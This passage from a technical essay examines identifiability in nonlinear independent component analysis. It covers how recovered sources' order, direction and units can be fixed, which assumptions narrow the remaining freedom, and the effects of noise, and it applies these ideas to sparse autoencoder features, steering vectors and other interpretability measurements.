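Thresholds set at a percentile do not depend on the coordinate's units once the labs have matched directions. The 90th percentile is 2.30 for s₁ and 0.83 for ln s₁, but both labs flag exactly the waiting times above 2.30. A lab that had recovered exp(−s₁) would flag the waiting times below 0.11 until it reversed its coordinate. Labs can also define interventions by percentiles instead of fixed amounts. Raising the coordinate from the 50th to the 60th percentile changes the waiting time from 0.69 to 0.92 in both models, if the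 labs use the same reference population.

Independence tests for causal direction do not depend on the coordinates' units, because independent variables stay independent under any elementwise transformation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that the unknown order of the coordinates is not a problem either, because causal discovery can determine it. Suppose we know that one of two measurements influences the other, with no hidden common causes, but we don't know which is the cause. To find out, we test each measurement for independence from each coordinate.

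| | Coordinate for s₁ | Coordinate for s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = s₁ + s₂ | Dependent | Dependent |
| x₂ = s₂ | Independent | Dependent |

Only x₂ is independent of one of the coordinates, so x₂ is the cause and x₁ is the effect. Renumbering the coordinates swaps the columns but does not change this conclusion.

An observed variable can also define a direction. Suppose a coordinate recovered from photographs represents a lamp's output, but rises with the output in one lab's model and falls in another's. The two labs can agree to reverse any version that falls as the photographs become brighter. The coordinate then rises with brightness in both models, and any further finding about that direction, such as that shadows become sharper, also holds in both. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) makes a similar point about models of brain activity whose latent variables are determined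 only up to an invertible linear map. Observers who record the brain's inputs and the resulting behaviour may be able to align the latent variables with experimental ones.

### Order, direction, zero, scale and units

Resolving the **order** means working out which coordinate belongs to which source. Two recordings that differ only in the amount of traffic would be enough, because only the traffic coordinate changes between them. Without such recordings, labs can agree to sort the coordinates by an invariant, such as the divergence between a coordinate's distributions at two chosen values of u. Sorting by variance doesn't work, because each lab's variances depend on its own scales.

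We can use the same pair of recordings to fix the direction of the traffic coordinate if we know which one contains more traffic. We can also use the sign of the coordinate's rank correlation with an agreed variable, unless that correlation is zero. Some natural conventions fail, such as making every skewness positive. In the example, s₁ has skewness 2, so the lab with s₁ would change nothing. The skewness of ln s₁ is about −1.14, so the other lab would reverse its coordinate, and the labs would end up with opposite directions.

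A meaningful zero requires an observation in which the source is absent, such as a recording from a day when the road was closed. Each lab can then subtract its own coordinate's value on that day. Without such a recording, subtracting the median is safe, and a positive value then means "above the median" in every model whose coordinate increases in the same direction. Subtracting the mean, as is usual in linear ICA, can give the same observation different signs in different models. For example, a waiting time of 0.8 is below the mean of s₁ (1), but its logarithm, −0.22, is above the mean of ln s₁ (−0.58).

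The **scale** determines which changes in the coordinate count as equal, and fixing it here requires an entire increasing function. A calibrated sound meter could supply that function if it measured the traffic alone at many levels, since each lab could then plot its coordinate against the meter's readings. The closer together the readings are, the less the gaps between them matter. If coordinate values of 3 and 5 correspond to 60 and 64 decibels, a value of 4 must correspond to a level between 60 and 64. Percentiles provide a conventional scale without a meter, and distances between decoded observations can sometimes provide another.

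Units are still missing when the labs agree on which steps are equal but not on how large a step is. A lab might know from physics that its coordinate is proportional to sound power without knowing how many watts one step represents. One known difference is enough to set the size of a step, just as the freezing and boiling points of water set the size of a degree Celsius. The standard deviation is also a workable conventional unit at this stage, because the labs' coordinates differ only by straight-line functions.

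### Three views of the remaining freedom

Hyvärinen and Morioka write that sources are "meaningfully defined only up to a strictly monotonic transformation", and compare this freedom to the arbitrary constant in linear ICA. Their view is right within the model, which contains no true scale. But the traffic in the street has a sound power in watts whether or not anyone fits a model to the recordings. If the analyst wants to know that power, the result is incomplete without the scale.

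Xi and Bloem-Reddy argue that many uses, including shifts of a coordinate, require a model in which each observation has a unique latent value. In such a model, every task is identifiable. They are wary of justifying this requirement by saying that the model recovers the true sources, because that requires believing that the latent variables exist and that the model contains the true distribution. They propose, among other things, fixing the source distributions before training, and they ask researchers to publish those distributions so that others can reproduce the results.

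Even if a model is strongly identifiable once the source distributions are fixed, agreement between labs doesn't calibrate the recovered coordinate. If every lab fixes the first source's distribution as exponential with mean 1, they will all find that adding 1 to the first recovered coordinate turns (5, 3) into (6, 3). If they all instead use the distribution of the logarithm of such a variable, they will all get (8.44, 3). The data fit both choices equally well, so the labs' agreement is no evidence about the size of the change in the street.

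Syrota and colleagues think users seldom need coordinates, because in their experience experts in other fields "rarely assign meaning to the coordinates" and care more about relationships such as distances. In their example, two models trained on the same gene-activity data found similar clusters of cells but placed the clusters at different distances from each other. A biologist who wants to know which cell types are most alike needs reliable distances and can ignore the axes. However, their claim is based on experience rather than a survey of users, and questions about causes usually concern particular variables.

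The choice between these views should depend on the task. An engineer who wants to know what a recording would sound like with 3 decibels less traffic needs a calibrated coordinate. Neither a unique latent value nor a distance is enough unless someone has measured traffic noise. An engineer who wants to hear Monday's birdsong with Sunday's traffic can replace Monday's traffic coordinate with Sunday's, which requires no calibration.

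### Comparing two training runs

Coordinates from two training runs can look unrelated even if both runs recovered the sources perfectly. Suppose the sources s₁ and s₂ are independent, and one run returns (s₁, s₂) while the other returns (−ln s₂, s₁³). The rank correlation is zero between the two first coordinates and between the two second coordinates. If we swap the second run's coordinates and flip the sign of the one that contains s₂, both rank correlations become 1.

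One encodes the same observations with both models and then pairs their coordinates. The pairing follows the same procedure as for the MCC, except that it uses rank correlations and the second run replaces the true sources. The signs of the correlations show which coordinates to reverse. With ten coordinates in random order and random directions, each has only a 1 in 20 chance of already having the right position and direction.

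Agreement after matching shows that training is repeatable, but not that it has found the sources. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates these two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if every run gives the same one up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if it corresponds to particular hidden components of the process that generated the data. Two runs that both returned the total and the share of the waiting times would agree perfectly, although neither would have found the sources.

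The same issue arises with sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret neural networks. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's internal activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. To compare two runs, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calculates the absolute cosine similarity between each feature in one run and each feature in the other, and finds the best one-to-one pairing. It also counts the features whose best similarity exceeds 0.7. The count matters because one-to-one pairing matches even unrelated features when nothing better is available.

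*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features after matching, so different numbering can't explain the disagreement. The unshared features were often interpretable, so a clear human description of a feature is weak evidence that another run would find it.

Two sparse autoencoders with identical dictionaries can still assign different weights to the same activation, so matching the dictionaries is not enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen without any loss of accuracy. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and an encoder may use two nonzero weights. The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction, but it is also the sum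 of the last two, each with a weight of about 1.41. Two encoders could therefore represent the same activation with entirely different features. Nelson and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable only if both the dictionary and the weights agree across runs, up to order, sign and a small error.

### Features of trained networks

The test for identifiable tasks also applies to claims about a trained network's features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state which quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish, and then to check whether that set of explanations is small enough for the task. One of its examples is a type of sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in unknown concepts. In theory, the method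 recovers these concepts up to order and scaling, but it won't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

Scaling is a much smaller freedom than an arbitrary elementwise transformation, so more uses of a feature are independent of its units. Setting a feature to zero or doubling it has the same effect in every equivalent model, because multiplying the feature by a constant leaves zero where it is and preserves the ratios between its values. Adding 1 to a feature still depends on its units, as does comparing the values of two features. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for more attention to the consistency of sparse autoencoder features, giving every direction a length of one reduces the unknown factor to 1 or −1. Adding 1 then moves the activation vector by one unit of length, and labs that have matched signs will agree on the result.

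The freedom is larger for steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its answers, for example to make them more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that a vector v with strength 2 is the same intervention as 2v with strength 1, so a strength can't be interpreted without the vector's length. They also argue that many different directions have the same effect, because one can add to v any direction that does not affect the output. In tests on two models, adding random perpendicular directions changed the measured traits by about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average, which they consider negligible.

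This is good evidence that behaviour alone leaves the direction poorly determined. It doesn't establish exact equivalence, which would require the added direction to have no effect on any prompt. The proof assumes that the same directions are ineffective for every prompt, but the matrix of output derivatives changes with the prompt.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applies the test to parallel analysis, a method meant to count the important components in a language model's activations. Parallel analysis shuffles the values within each coordinate separately and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. One can rotate the hidden coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing the model's outputs, so a statistic that describes the model's function should not change either.

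Two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1 show why it fails. Shuffling leaves these variances unchanged, so the largest component's variance of 4 does not exceed the shuffled reference, and the count is zero. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 2.5 and are correlated. The components still have variances of 4 and 1, but shuffling destroys the correlation and gives a reference of about 2.5 in a large sample, so the count is one.

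Karasan tested five language models with 75 rotations in total. The median rate of disagreement was 0.79 for the component count and 0.26 for a decision based on that count about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Repeating the shuffling with a different random seed, without a rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions, so an analyst who checked only random seeds would have considered the method reliable. Alternative scores that do not depend on the rotation distinguished the texts about equally well, so using them here would have lost little or no accuracy.

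## Assumptions that reduce the remaining freedom

An added assumption can narrow the choice of elementwise functions only if some of those functions break it. We can test this by taking a model that satisfies the assumption, replacing each source sᵢ by tᵢ = hᵢ(sᵢ), and changing the mixing function f so that the data stay the same. If the new model always satisfies the assumption too, the assumption doesn't narrow the choice of hᵢ, though it may still rule out false sources that are mixtures of the true ones.

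Many proposals restrict the Jacobian of f. The substitution multiplies column i of the Jacobian by gᵢ′(tᵢ), where gᵢ is the inverse of hᵢ, so we can test each assumption by checking how it restricts these factors.

| Assumption about the Jacobian | Demand on the factors | Elementwise functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse pattern of zeros | None | All |
| Perpendicular columns | None | All |
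| Diverse influence | None | All |
| Constant volume | Their product is 1 or −1 | Straight lines whose slopes multiply to 1 or −1 |
| Perpendicular columns of equal length (conformal mixing) | All have the same size | Straight lines with the same slope, apart from sign |
| Perpendicular columns of length one (isometric mixing) | Each is 1 or −1 | Shifts and flips |

### Zeros, right angles and diverse influence

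Structural sparsity, the condition in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, leaves every elementwise function possible, because multiplying a column of the Jacobian by a nonzero factor neither creates nor removes zeros. But it can separate even Gaussian sources in a linear mixture, which independence alone cannot. In the earlier example, three microphones each pick up a different pair of the three sources. If the mixture is linear and each microphone picks up its two sources equally loudly, the mixing matrix has six nonzero entries. Rotating sources 1 and 2 by 45 degrees removes one nonzero entry and adds two. The rotated model therefore has seven, and an analyst who prefers the sparsest matrix rejects it. Doubling a source leaves the count at six, so the same preference cannot rule out a change of scale.

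The paper also tests the approach on images of triangles generated from four independent Gaussian variables. On visual inspection, the four recovered coordinates appeared to control rotation, width, height and grey level. Sparsity is less plausible when every source affects every measurement. The paper gives the example of a safari park where all the microphones are so close together that each one records almost every animal.

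Some questions can be answered using only the zeros in the Jacobian of the unmixing function. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) studies observed variables that influence one another and are each subject to an independent Gaussian disturbance. The disturbances are the sources, and the pattern of zeros shows which variables directly influence which. The paper proves that data from two additional environments, in which the disturbances have different scales, are generally enough to determine this pattern, however many variables there are. Recovering the disturbances themselves usually requires more environments as the number of variables grows.

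*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* assumes that the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every point. Changing the columns' lengths keeps them perpendicular, so this assumption also does not determine the sources' units. It is not yet known whether the assumption separates the sources. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* conjectures that it does in typical cases, but also constructs exceptions. If the two measurements are independent standard Gaussians, they could themselves be the sources. But their distance from the origin and their angle are also independent, and the Jacobian of polar coordinates has perpendicular columns, so distance and angle are equally good candidates. The same problem arises for any smooth distribution of observations that is the same in every direction. The paper considers such distributions too special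 to be a general obstacle.

Requiring the columns of f's Jacobian to be perpendicular provably rules out gradual distortions that leave the edge of the sources' domain fixed. When two sources are uniform on a square, for example, one can draw a circle inside it and rotate each point in the circle about the centre, by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the centre and falls smoothly to zero at the circle. The points remain uniform on the square, so the new coordinates are independent, although each now depends on both sources. Without restrictions on f, increasing the angle gradually from zero gives a continuous family of false solutions. The perpendicularity requirement excludes this family, but there could still be isolated false solutions that no gradual change can reach.

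*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) does not require zeros or right angles in the Jacobian, or independent sources. Instead, it restricts the Jacobian's rows. Each row lists how one measurement responds to the sources, so with two sources it is a point in the plane. At every value of the sources, all the rows must lie inside a diamond with corners at ±w₁ on one axis and ±w₂ on the other. The rows must also be spread widely enough that the smallest convex shape around them contains the largest ellipse that fits in the diamond. This shape and the ellipse may touch only on the diamond's sides.

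For example, eight measurements with the rows (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) satisfy the condition with w₁ = w₂ = 1, although every measurement responds to both sources. If we divide the second source by 10, its column becomes ten times as large, and the new rows (±0.9, ±1) and (±0.1, ±9) satisfy the condition with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10. In general, multiplying the columns by nonzero factors turns one diamond into another and its largest ellipse into the new diamond's largest ellipse. Since w₁ and w₂ may vary with the sources, the same argument applies to nonlinear elementwise functions as well as linear ones. Diverse influence therefore does not rule out any elementwise function. Nguyen and Fu claim recovery "up to acceptable ambiguities", and these must include all such functions.

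A training criterion can depend on units even when the assumption behind it does not. In the sparsity experiments, the criterion penalizes the sum of the absolute entries of the unmixing function's Jacobian, because counting nonzero entries is impractical. Doubling a recovered coordinate doubles its contribution to that sum. Nguyen and Fu maximize the volume that the columns span while limiting the sum of absolute entries in each row, and both quantities change with the units. If repeated training runs settle on similar scales, the criterion may be the reason, so their agreement is not evidence about the sources.

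### Equal stretching in every direction

A conformal mixing function preserves angles: near any point it acts like a rotation, possibly with a reflection, combined with a stretch by the same factor λ in all directions. The columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and all have length λ. After an elementwise substitution, column i has length λ|gᵢ′(tᵢ)|. For the new mixing function to be conformal as well, these lengths must be equal, so

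|g₁′(t₁)| = |g₂′(t₂)| for all t₁ and t₂.

If we change t₁ and hold t₂ fixed, the right side stays the same, so the left side must too. Both sides therefore equal a constant. Each source is then a straight-line function of its recovered coordinate, and all the lines are equally steep. If the mixing is isometric, meaning it preserves lengths as well as angles, λ is 1 in both models. The constant must then also be 1, so only shifts and flips remain.

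In the earlier polar example, where x₁ = r cos θ and x₂ = r sin θ, the Jacobian columns for r and θ have lengths 1 and r, so the mixing is not conformal. If we use ln r instead of r, both columns have length r. An analyst who assumes conformal mixing will therefore report ln r and θ, up to order, flips, shifts and a common scale. Because the scale is common, changes in the two sources can be compared, and equal small steps in ln r and θ move the observation equally far from any starting point.

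This calculation assumes that the sources are already separated. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that if the mixing is conformal, the sources can also be separated without an auxiliary variable. With three or more sources, at most one may be Gaussian, and each must have a density that is smooth and positive on some interval. With two sources, each density must lie between two positive constants on a bounded interval and be zero outside it.

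Assuming that the mixing function is conformal or isometric makes the model very restrictive. If there are at least three sources and as many measurements as sources, a theorem by Liouville shows that the only conformal functions are shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling, inversion, and combinations of these. Inversion moves a point at distance d from some centre to distance 1/d in the same direction. An isometric function with equally many sources and measurements is just a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so the mixture is linear. Both assumptions allow more kinds of function when the measurements outnumber the sources, as when a flat sheet of paper curls up in space. Whether a mixture is conformal also depends on the units of the measurements. Recording one microphone in millivolts and the other in volts would usually make a conformal mixture non-conformal.

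The paper adds that it may be more natural to leave each source's scale open. Its Corollary 1 therefore allows an arbitrary increasing function of each source before the conformal mixing. This restores the full elementwise freedom, as the test predicts. Conformality determines the units only if we assume that the sources enter the mixing on their natural scale, with no nonlinear function applied first.

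### Constant volume

A volume-preserving mixing function has a Jacobian determinant of 1, so it can change the shape of a small region but not its volume. If the elementwise substitution also preserves volume, the product of the factors gᵢ′(tᵢ) must have absolute value 1 everywhere. Each factor depends on a different coordinate, so each must be constant. The elementwise functions can therefore only scale and shift their inputs, and the scalings must compensate for one another, for example by halving one source when another is doubled.

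Unlike sparsity, constant volume rules out nonlinear rescaling of individual sources but does not separate the sources. The rotation inside the circle preserves area, so it still gives false solutions for uniform sources under this assumption. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* constructs similar false solutions for any sufficiently smooth source distribution, even if the analyst knows that distribution in advance.

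Volume preservation and Gaussian sources are therefore useful together. Corollary 1 of *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* applies when some other condition, such as sparsity, has already separated the sources. If the mixing preserves volume and the sources are independent Gaussians, each recovered coordinate is a linear function of its source (the proof also allows an offset). The corollary states these conditions only for the true model, but the proof also requires the fitted model to preserve volume and have Gaussian sources.

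Either condition is enough on its own. If both mixing functions preserve volume, every elementwise function is a straight line by the argument above, whatever the source distributions are. If instead both models have Gaussian sources, each elementwise function must carry one Gaussian distribution to another. An increasing function can do this only by matching percentiles, which makes it a straight line. A decreasing function must also be a straight line, with the opposite slope. The corollary therefore applies more widely than its wording suggests, for example to waiting times in a volume-preserving mixture.

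### Fixed source distributions

Restricting the sources instead of the mixing function is easier, because the analyst can simply choose their distributions before training. Suppose a source has the distribution function F, so that F(s) is the probability of a value of at most s. An elementwise function h is allowed only if h(s) has the same distribution. If h is increasing, it must preserve every percentile, so it is the identity. If it is decreasing, it must send each percentile p to 1 − p, which gives

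h(s) = F⁻¹(1 − F(s)).

For a waiting time with mean 1, this reflection maps s to −ln(1 − e^(−s)). It swaps 2 and 0.145 and leaves the median, 0.69, unchanged.

Fixing one distribution per source therefore leaves the same finite set of orders and orientations as converting every coordinate to percentiles. Prescribing different distributions for different sources does not fix their order, because a function of one variable can give source 2 the distribution intended for source 1. Fixing the distributions also does not separate the sources. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that it is very difficult in general to construct a distribution that no transformation except the identity preserves.

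Fixing a source's distribution at several values of the auxiliary variable u usually rules out the reflection as well. A decreasing function that preserves a distribution must leave its median unchanged, and a decreasing function can leave at most one value unchanged. If an exponentially distributed waiting time has mean 1 at one value of u and 1/2 at another, the medians are 0.69 and 0.35, so no decreasing function can preserve both distributions. Gaussian sources are an exception if only their variance changes with u. If their mean is always μ, the reflection 2μ − s preserves the distribution at every value of u, however many are used. The Laplacian sources in many simulations are also an exception, because they are always symmetric about zero.

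Theorem 4.5 of Xi and Bloem-Reddy gives conditions under which nothing at all remains undetermined. In environment e, the joint density of the sources has the fixed form

m(s) exp(ηₑ · T(s))/Zₑ,

where T(s) lists K statistics, ηₑ lists their K weights, and Zₑ makes the density integrate to one. The baseline m must be positive everywhere, T must take a different value at every s, and the analyst needs K + 1 environments with suitable weights. The mixing function only has to be one-to-one and have the same set of possible outputs in every model.

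To see why this works, let A be a map that preserves all these distributions. The stretching factor of A cancels when we compare the densities in two environments, so their ratio must be the same at s and at A(s). Taking logarithms gives

(ηₑ − η₀) · T(A(s)) = (ηₑ − η₀) · T(s).

If the K differences ηₑ − η₀ are linearly independent, then T(A(s)) = T(s), so A(s) = s except on a set of probability zero.

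The published theorem requires only that the weights span the K-dimensional space. This condition is slightly too weak. Take two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 and means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) in three environments. Here T(s) = s, and the weights, which equal the means, span the plane. But the three means lie on one line, and reflecting the plane in that line preserves all three distributions. The reflection sends (s₁, s₂) to (1 − s₂, 1 − s₁), which swaps and reverses the sources. The proof relies on the differences between the weights being linearly independent, so adding this as a condition repairs the theorem.

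Means that do not lie on one line, such as (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), meet the repaired condition. The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) recovers such sources only up to a rotation because it also learns the means, and freezing the means excludes the rotations. Freezing does not remove the sign flips when the sources have zero mean and only their variances change. The theorem does not apply in that case because the statistics are the squares s₁² and s₂², which are the same for a source and its negative.

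### Triangular mixing

Xi and Bloem-Reddy reach the same result with a single environment by also restricting the mixing function to triangular increasing maps. In such a map, x₁ depends only on s₁, x₂ only on s₁ and s₂, and so on, and each xᵢ increases with sᵢ. Composing or inverting these maps gives another triangular increasing map, so the map between the sources of two equivalent models is also triangular and increasing. Exactly one such map, the Knothe–Rosenblatt transport, exists between any two distributions with positive densities. If both models have the same fixed source distribution, the map between their sources must therefore be the identity.

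With triangular mixing, independent sources are determined up to elementwise functions, even if their distributions are unknown and there is no auxiliary variable. These functions must be increasing, because a decreasing function of s₁ would make x₁ fall as the new source rises. Triangular mixing determines the order and orientation of the sources, but their units are determined only if their distributions are also fixed.

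The assumption holds only if the analyst lists the measurements in the right order. In the example of the two waiting times, the measurements are x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Listing x₂ first makes the mixture triangular, since x₂ depends on s₂ alone and x₁ on both. The conditional distribution function of x₁ given x₂ is then 1 − e^(−s₁), which is a function of s₁ alone, so the method succeeds. Listing x₁ first applies the same procedure, Darmois's construction, but leads to the total and the share, which are not the true sources. An analyst might know the right order from what causes what, for instance that one measured variable influences the other and not the reverse.

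### Equal steps over time

How a source changes can also fix its scale up to a straight line. Suppose that the step from one moment to the next has the same density k at every level of the source, so that the next value s′ has density k(s′ − s) given the current value s. If t = h(s) has this property too, with step density m, the change-of-variables formula gives

k(s′ − s) = m(h(s′) − h(s)) × |h′(s′)|.

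Setting s′ = s gives k(0) = m(0) × |h′(s)|. If k is continuous and positive at zero, |h′(s)| must be constant, so h is a straight line. If the analyst also fixes the step density in advance, its slope must be 1 or −1.

If traffic changes by similar percentages at all levels rather than by similar amounts, the logarithm of the traffic level, ln s, has equal steps, but s does not. An analyst who wrongly assumes equal steps in s will recover ln s up to a scale factor and an offset, find that the model fits perfectly, and mistake the result for the traffic level.

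### Whether the units are discovered or chosen

Fixing the source distribution in advance seems to set the units of the recovered sources by assumption. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that the practice raises questions about flexibility and interpretation, and they call the choice of distribution an unresolved problem. They defend the practice mainly on practical grounds. The only alternative they see is a model in which every possible change of coordinates would turn every allowed source distribution into one that is not allowed, and they think such a model would be hard to build in a flexible way. They suggest choosing the distributions to suit the task. They also point out that the analyst need not fix all of them, because the fixed distributions of a few environments can serve as a reference while the model learns the rest.

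The analyst can learn the distributions from data and then freeze them partway through training. This makes later results reproducible, but the data still don't determine the frozen values uniquely. In the Gaussian example with changing means, one lab might freeze the true means and another a rotated set. Neither model would have any remaining freedom, but their coordinates would still differ by a rotation.

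The objection is strongest when the analyst fixes a single distribution, because no data could contradict that choice once the sources are separated. Fixing several distributions is an assumption that data can refute. In the earlier example of a waiting time whose mean is 1 at one value of u and 1/2 at another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.19 on every scale. A model that fixed the means at 1 and 1/4 would imply a divergence of 0.64 and could not fit the data. A model that fixed the two distributions of e^(−s) would fit exactly as well as one that fixed the two correct distributions of s, so the data can test how the fixed distributions relate to each other but not the scale on which the analyst wrote them down.

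A model that assumes conformal mixing can more plausibly be said to discover a scale. For most mixtures, no choice of elementwise functions makes the Jacobian's columns perpendicular and equally long, so a model that achieves this has found a real regularity in how the sources affect the measurements. That regularity may not be the one the user cares about. In the polar example, requiring equal stretching selects ln r, whereas measuring how far the observation moves selects r. Both describe the data correctly, but a user who wants the radius in metres needs the second criterion.

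## Noise and failed assumptions

Most of the theorems so far assume that the sources determine every observation exactly, as x = f(s). Real instruments add noise, so x = f(s) + ε, where ε is a random error independent of the sources. With unlimited data, we can still recover the mixing function f up to the usual indeterminacies, but not the exact source values behind a single observation.

### Separating the noise from the signal

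The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) allows noise if the analyst knows its distribution. Let z = f(s) be the noise-free observation. Adding ε blurs the density of z, an operation that mathematicians call convolution. It becomes a multiplication if we describe each distribution by its characteristic function φ(ω), the average of e^(iωx), which shows how strongly the density varies at frequency ω:

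φ_x(ω) = φ_z(ω) × φ_ε(ω).

Dividing by φ_ε removes the effect of the noise on the distribution, which is called deconvolution. Khemakhem and colleagues require only that φ_ε is nonzero almost everywhere. If two models then give x the same distribution at every value of the auxiliary variable u, they also give z the same distribution, and the rest of the proof is the same as in the noiseless case.

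Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has φ_ε = e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero. For noise that is uniform between −1 and 1, φ_ε is sin(ω)/ω, which is zero only at isolated points. Noise with the density (1 − cos ε)/(πε²) violates the condition because its φ_ε is zero for all |ω| > 1, which erases all detail at those frequencies. Dividing by φ_ε can amplify errors even when the noise is Gaussian. With σ = 1, the division multiplies any error in φ_x at ω = 3 by about 90.

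Without knowledge of the noise, the division is impossible. If a single Gaussian measurement has variance 5, the signal and noise variances might be 4 and 1, or 3 and 2. Hälvä and colleagues use dependence over time or space to find the split. Noise that is independent from moment to moment cannot contribute to the relation between x(t) and x(t−1), so that relation comes from the signal. Their first theorem recovers both the distribution of the noise-free series and that of the noise, up to a constant that one can add to one and subtract from the other. It makes three assumptions about z:

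1. The probability that z lies further than r from the origin falls at least as fast as e^(−c rᵃ), for some c > 0 and some a > 3/2.
2. For some pair of moments t₁ and t₂, and for every vector η of complex numbers, the average of e^(η·z(t₂)) given z(t₁) is not zero for all values of z(t₁).
3. No weighted sum of the entries of z contains an independent Gaussian part.

These conditions prevent us from moving part of the signal into the noise. Suppose that z(t) includes a term w(t) that is independent of everything else and of its own past, so that it could just as well be noise. If w is Gaussian, condition 3 excludes it. If w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of e^(ηw) is cosh η, which is zero at η = iπ/2. The average in condition 2 then has cosh η as a factor, so it is also zero there whatever z(t₁) is, and condition 2 excludes w. Among variables with tails as light as condition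 1 requires, only Gaussians and constants have no such zero, so the three conditions cover every case.

The noise may have any distribution, even one with infinite variance or dependence between sensors, but it must be additive, independent of the signal and identically distributed at all times. The tail condition excludes even linear mixtures of Laplacian sources, because these sources have a = 1. Sensors that saturate produce bounded signals, which satisfy conditions 1 and 3.

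Once the noise is removed, the second theorem recovers the sources up to order and elementwise transformation, under the same conditions on dependence over time as permutation-contrastive learning. The theorem also requires the sources to be independent without conditioning on u, and Hälvä and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether this is realistic.

The experiments tested Δ-SNICA, a model in which each source follows a linear rule that changes with its own hidden state. The simulated series had 100,000 time points, with 12 or 24 measurements at each. The text gives 3 and 6 as the corresponding numbers of sources, but a figure caption gives 6 and 12. Δ-SNICA had the highest MCC, ahead of a linear model, a version of independent innovation analysis, and an iVAE that received the true hidden states. The comparison favoured Δ-SNICA because the data came from its own model. The other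 models that allow for noise also predicted the noise-free observations well despite their lower MCC, so predicting them well is not evidence that a model has found the sources.

In a second experiment, Hälvä and colleagues trained the model on resting brain recordings from magnetoencephalography. They then used its features to tell whether a person was receiving sounds or images, and did so more accurately than with features from innovation analysis. Neither experiment tests the most striking part of the theory, which covers non-Gaussian noise, because Δ-SNICA does not model such noise.

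### Estimating the sources behind one observation

Even an analyst who knows f and the noise distribution exactly can only compute a posterior distribution over the source values given x. This distribution is wider where the measurements respond less strongly to the source. Suppose a sensor saturates, with x = 1 − e^(−s), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Near s = 0, an error of one standard deviation moves the inferred source by about 0.01. At s = 4, the same error moves it to 3.56 or 4.79. Additional sensors would narrow this range, but a longer recording would not.

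An analyst who wants to report a single number for a source s could use the posterior mean or the posterior median. If h is a monotone transformation, the median of h(s) is h applied to the median of s, but this is not generally true of the mean.

| Observation | Posterior of ln s | Mean of s | Mean of ln s | Median of s | Median of ln s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.65 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
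| B | Gaussian, mean 0.3, standard deviation 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.3 |

If two analysts compare means, the one who recovered s will conclude that the waiting time was longer at A, while the one who recovered ln s will conclude that it was longer at B. If they compare medians, both will conclude that it was longer at B. The interval from the 5th to the 95th posterior percentile also contains the same waiting times in both models, but the most probable waiting time generally differs.

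Taking the median does not correct the error when a variational autoencoder's encoder returns a distribution of the wrong shape. iVAE's encoder usually returns a Gaussian, whose mean and median are equal. If the exact posterior is Gaussian for ln s, it is skewed for s, so a Gaussian encoder cannot be exact for both.

Noise can also mix sources in the estimates even when the model separates them. Let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ + n₁ and x₂ = s₂ + n₂, where the sources and the noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 at the current value of u. The posterior median of s₁ is 0.4x₁ − 0.2x₂, which equals 0.4s₁ + 0.2s₂ plus noise. Its correlation is 0.63 with s₁ and 0.32 with s₂. Undoing the mixing as if there were no noise gives x₁ − x₂, which does not depend on s₂ but is a less accurate estimate of s₁, with a correlation of only 0.58.

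When observations are noisy, analysts should take percentiles from the fitted source distribution, not from the list of estimates. For example, if a Gaussian source and its noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe x = 1, the posterior median is 0.5. This value is at the 69th percentile of the source's distribution but at the 76th percentile of all posterior medians, which vary less than the source does.

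### Sources that are dependent given the auxiliary variable

Suppose that birds sing louder when traffic is loud, so that s₂ = e₂ + 0.5s₁, where e₂ is independent of s₁ within each hour. A model with the sources s₁ and e₂ fits the data perfectly, because the mixing function can include the influence of traffic on the birds. If s₁ and e₂ satisfy the variability assumption, they are the only solution up to order and elementwise transformation. The analyst then recovers the traffic and the part of the birdsong that traffic does not explain, and cannot tell from the data that the second coordinate is not the birdsong itself. The same happens whenever one fixed invertible function turns the dependent sources into conditionally independent ones at every u.

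If the dependence between the sources changes with u, there may be no function that makes the outputs independent at every value of u. With only a few values of u, however, such a function can exist even when the sources are dependent, so the failed assumption can go unnoticed. For linear mixtures of two Gaussian sources with mean zero, some matrix always makes the outputs independent at two values of u, whether or not the sources are independent. For example, suppose both sources have variance 1 at u₀ and their correlation is 0.2. At u₁ they are uncorrelated, and the variance of s₁ has changed while that of s₂ is still 1.

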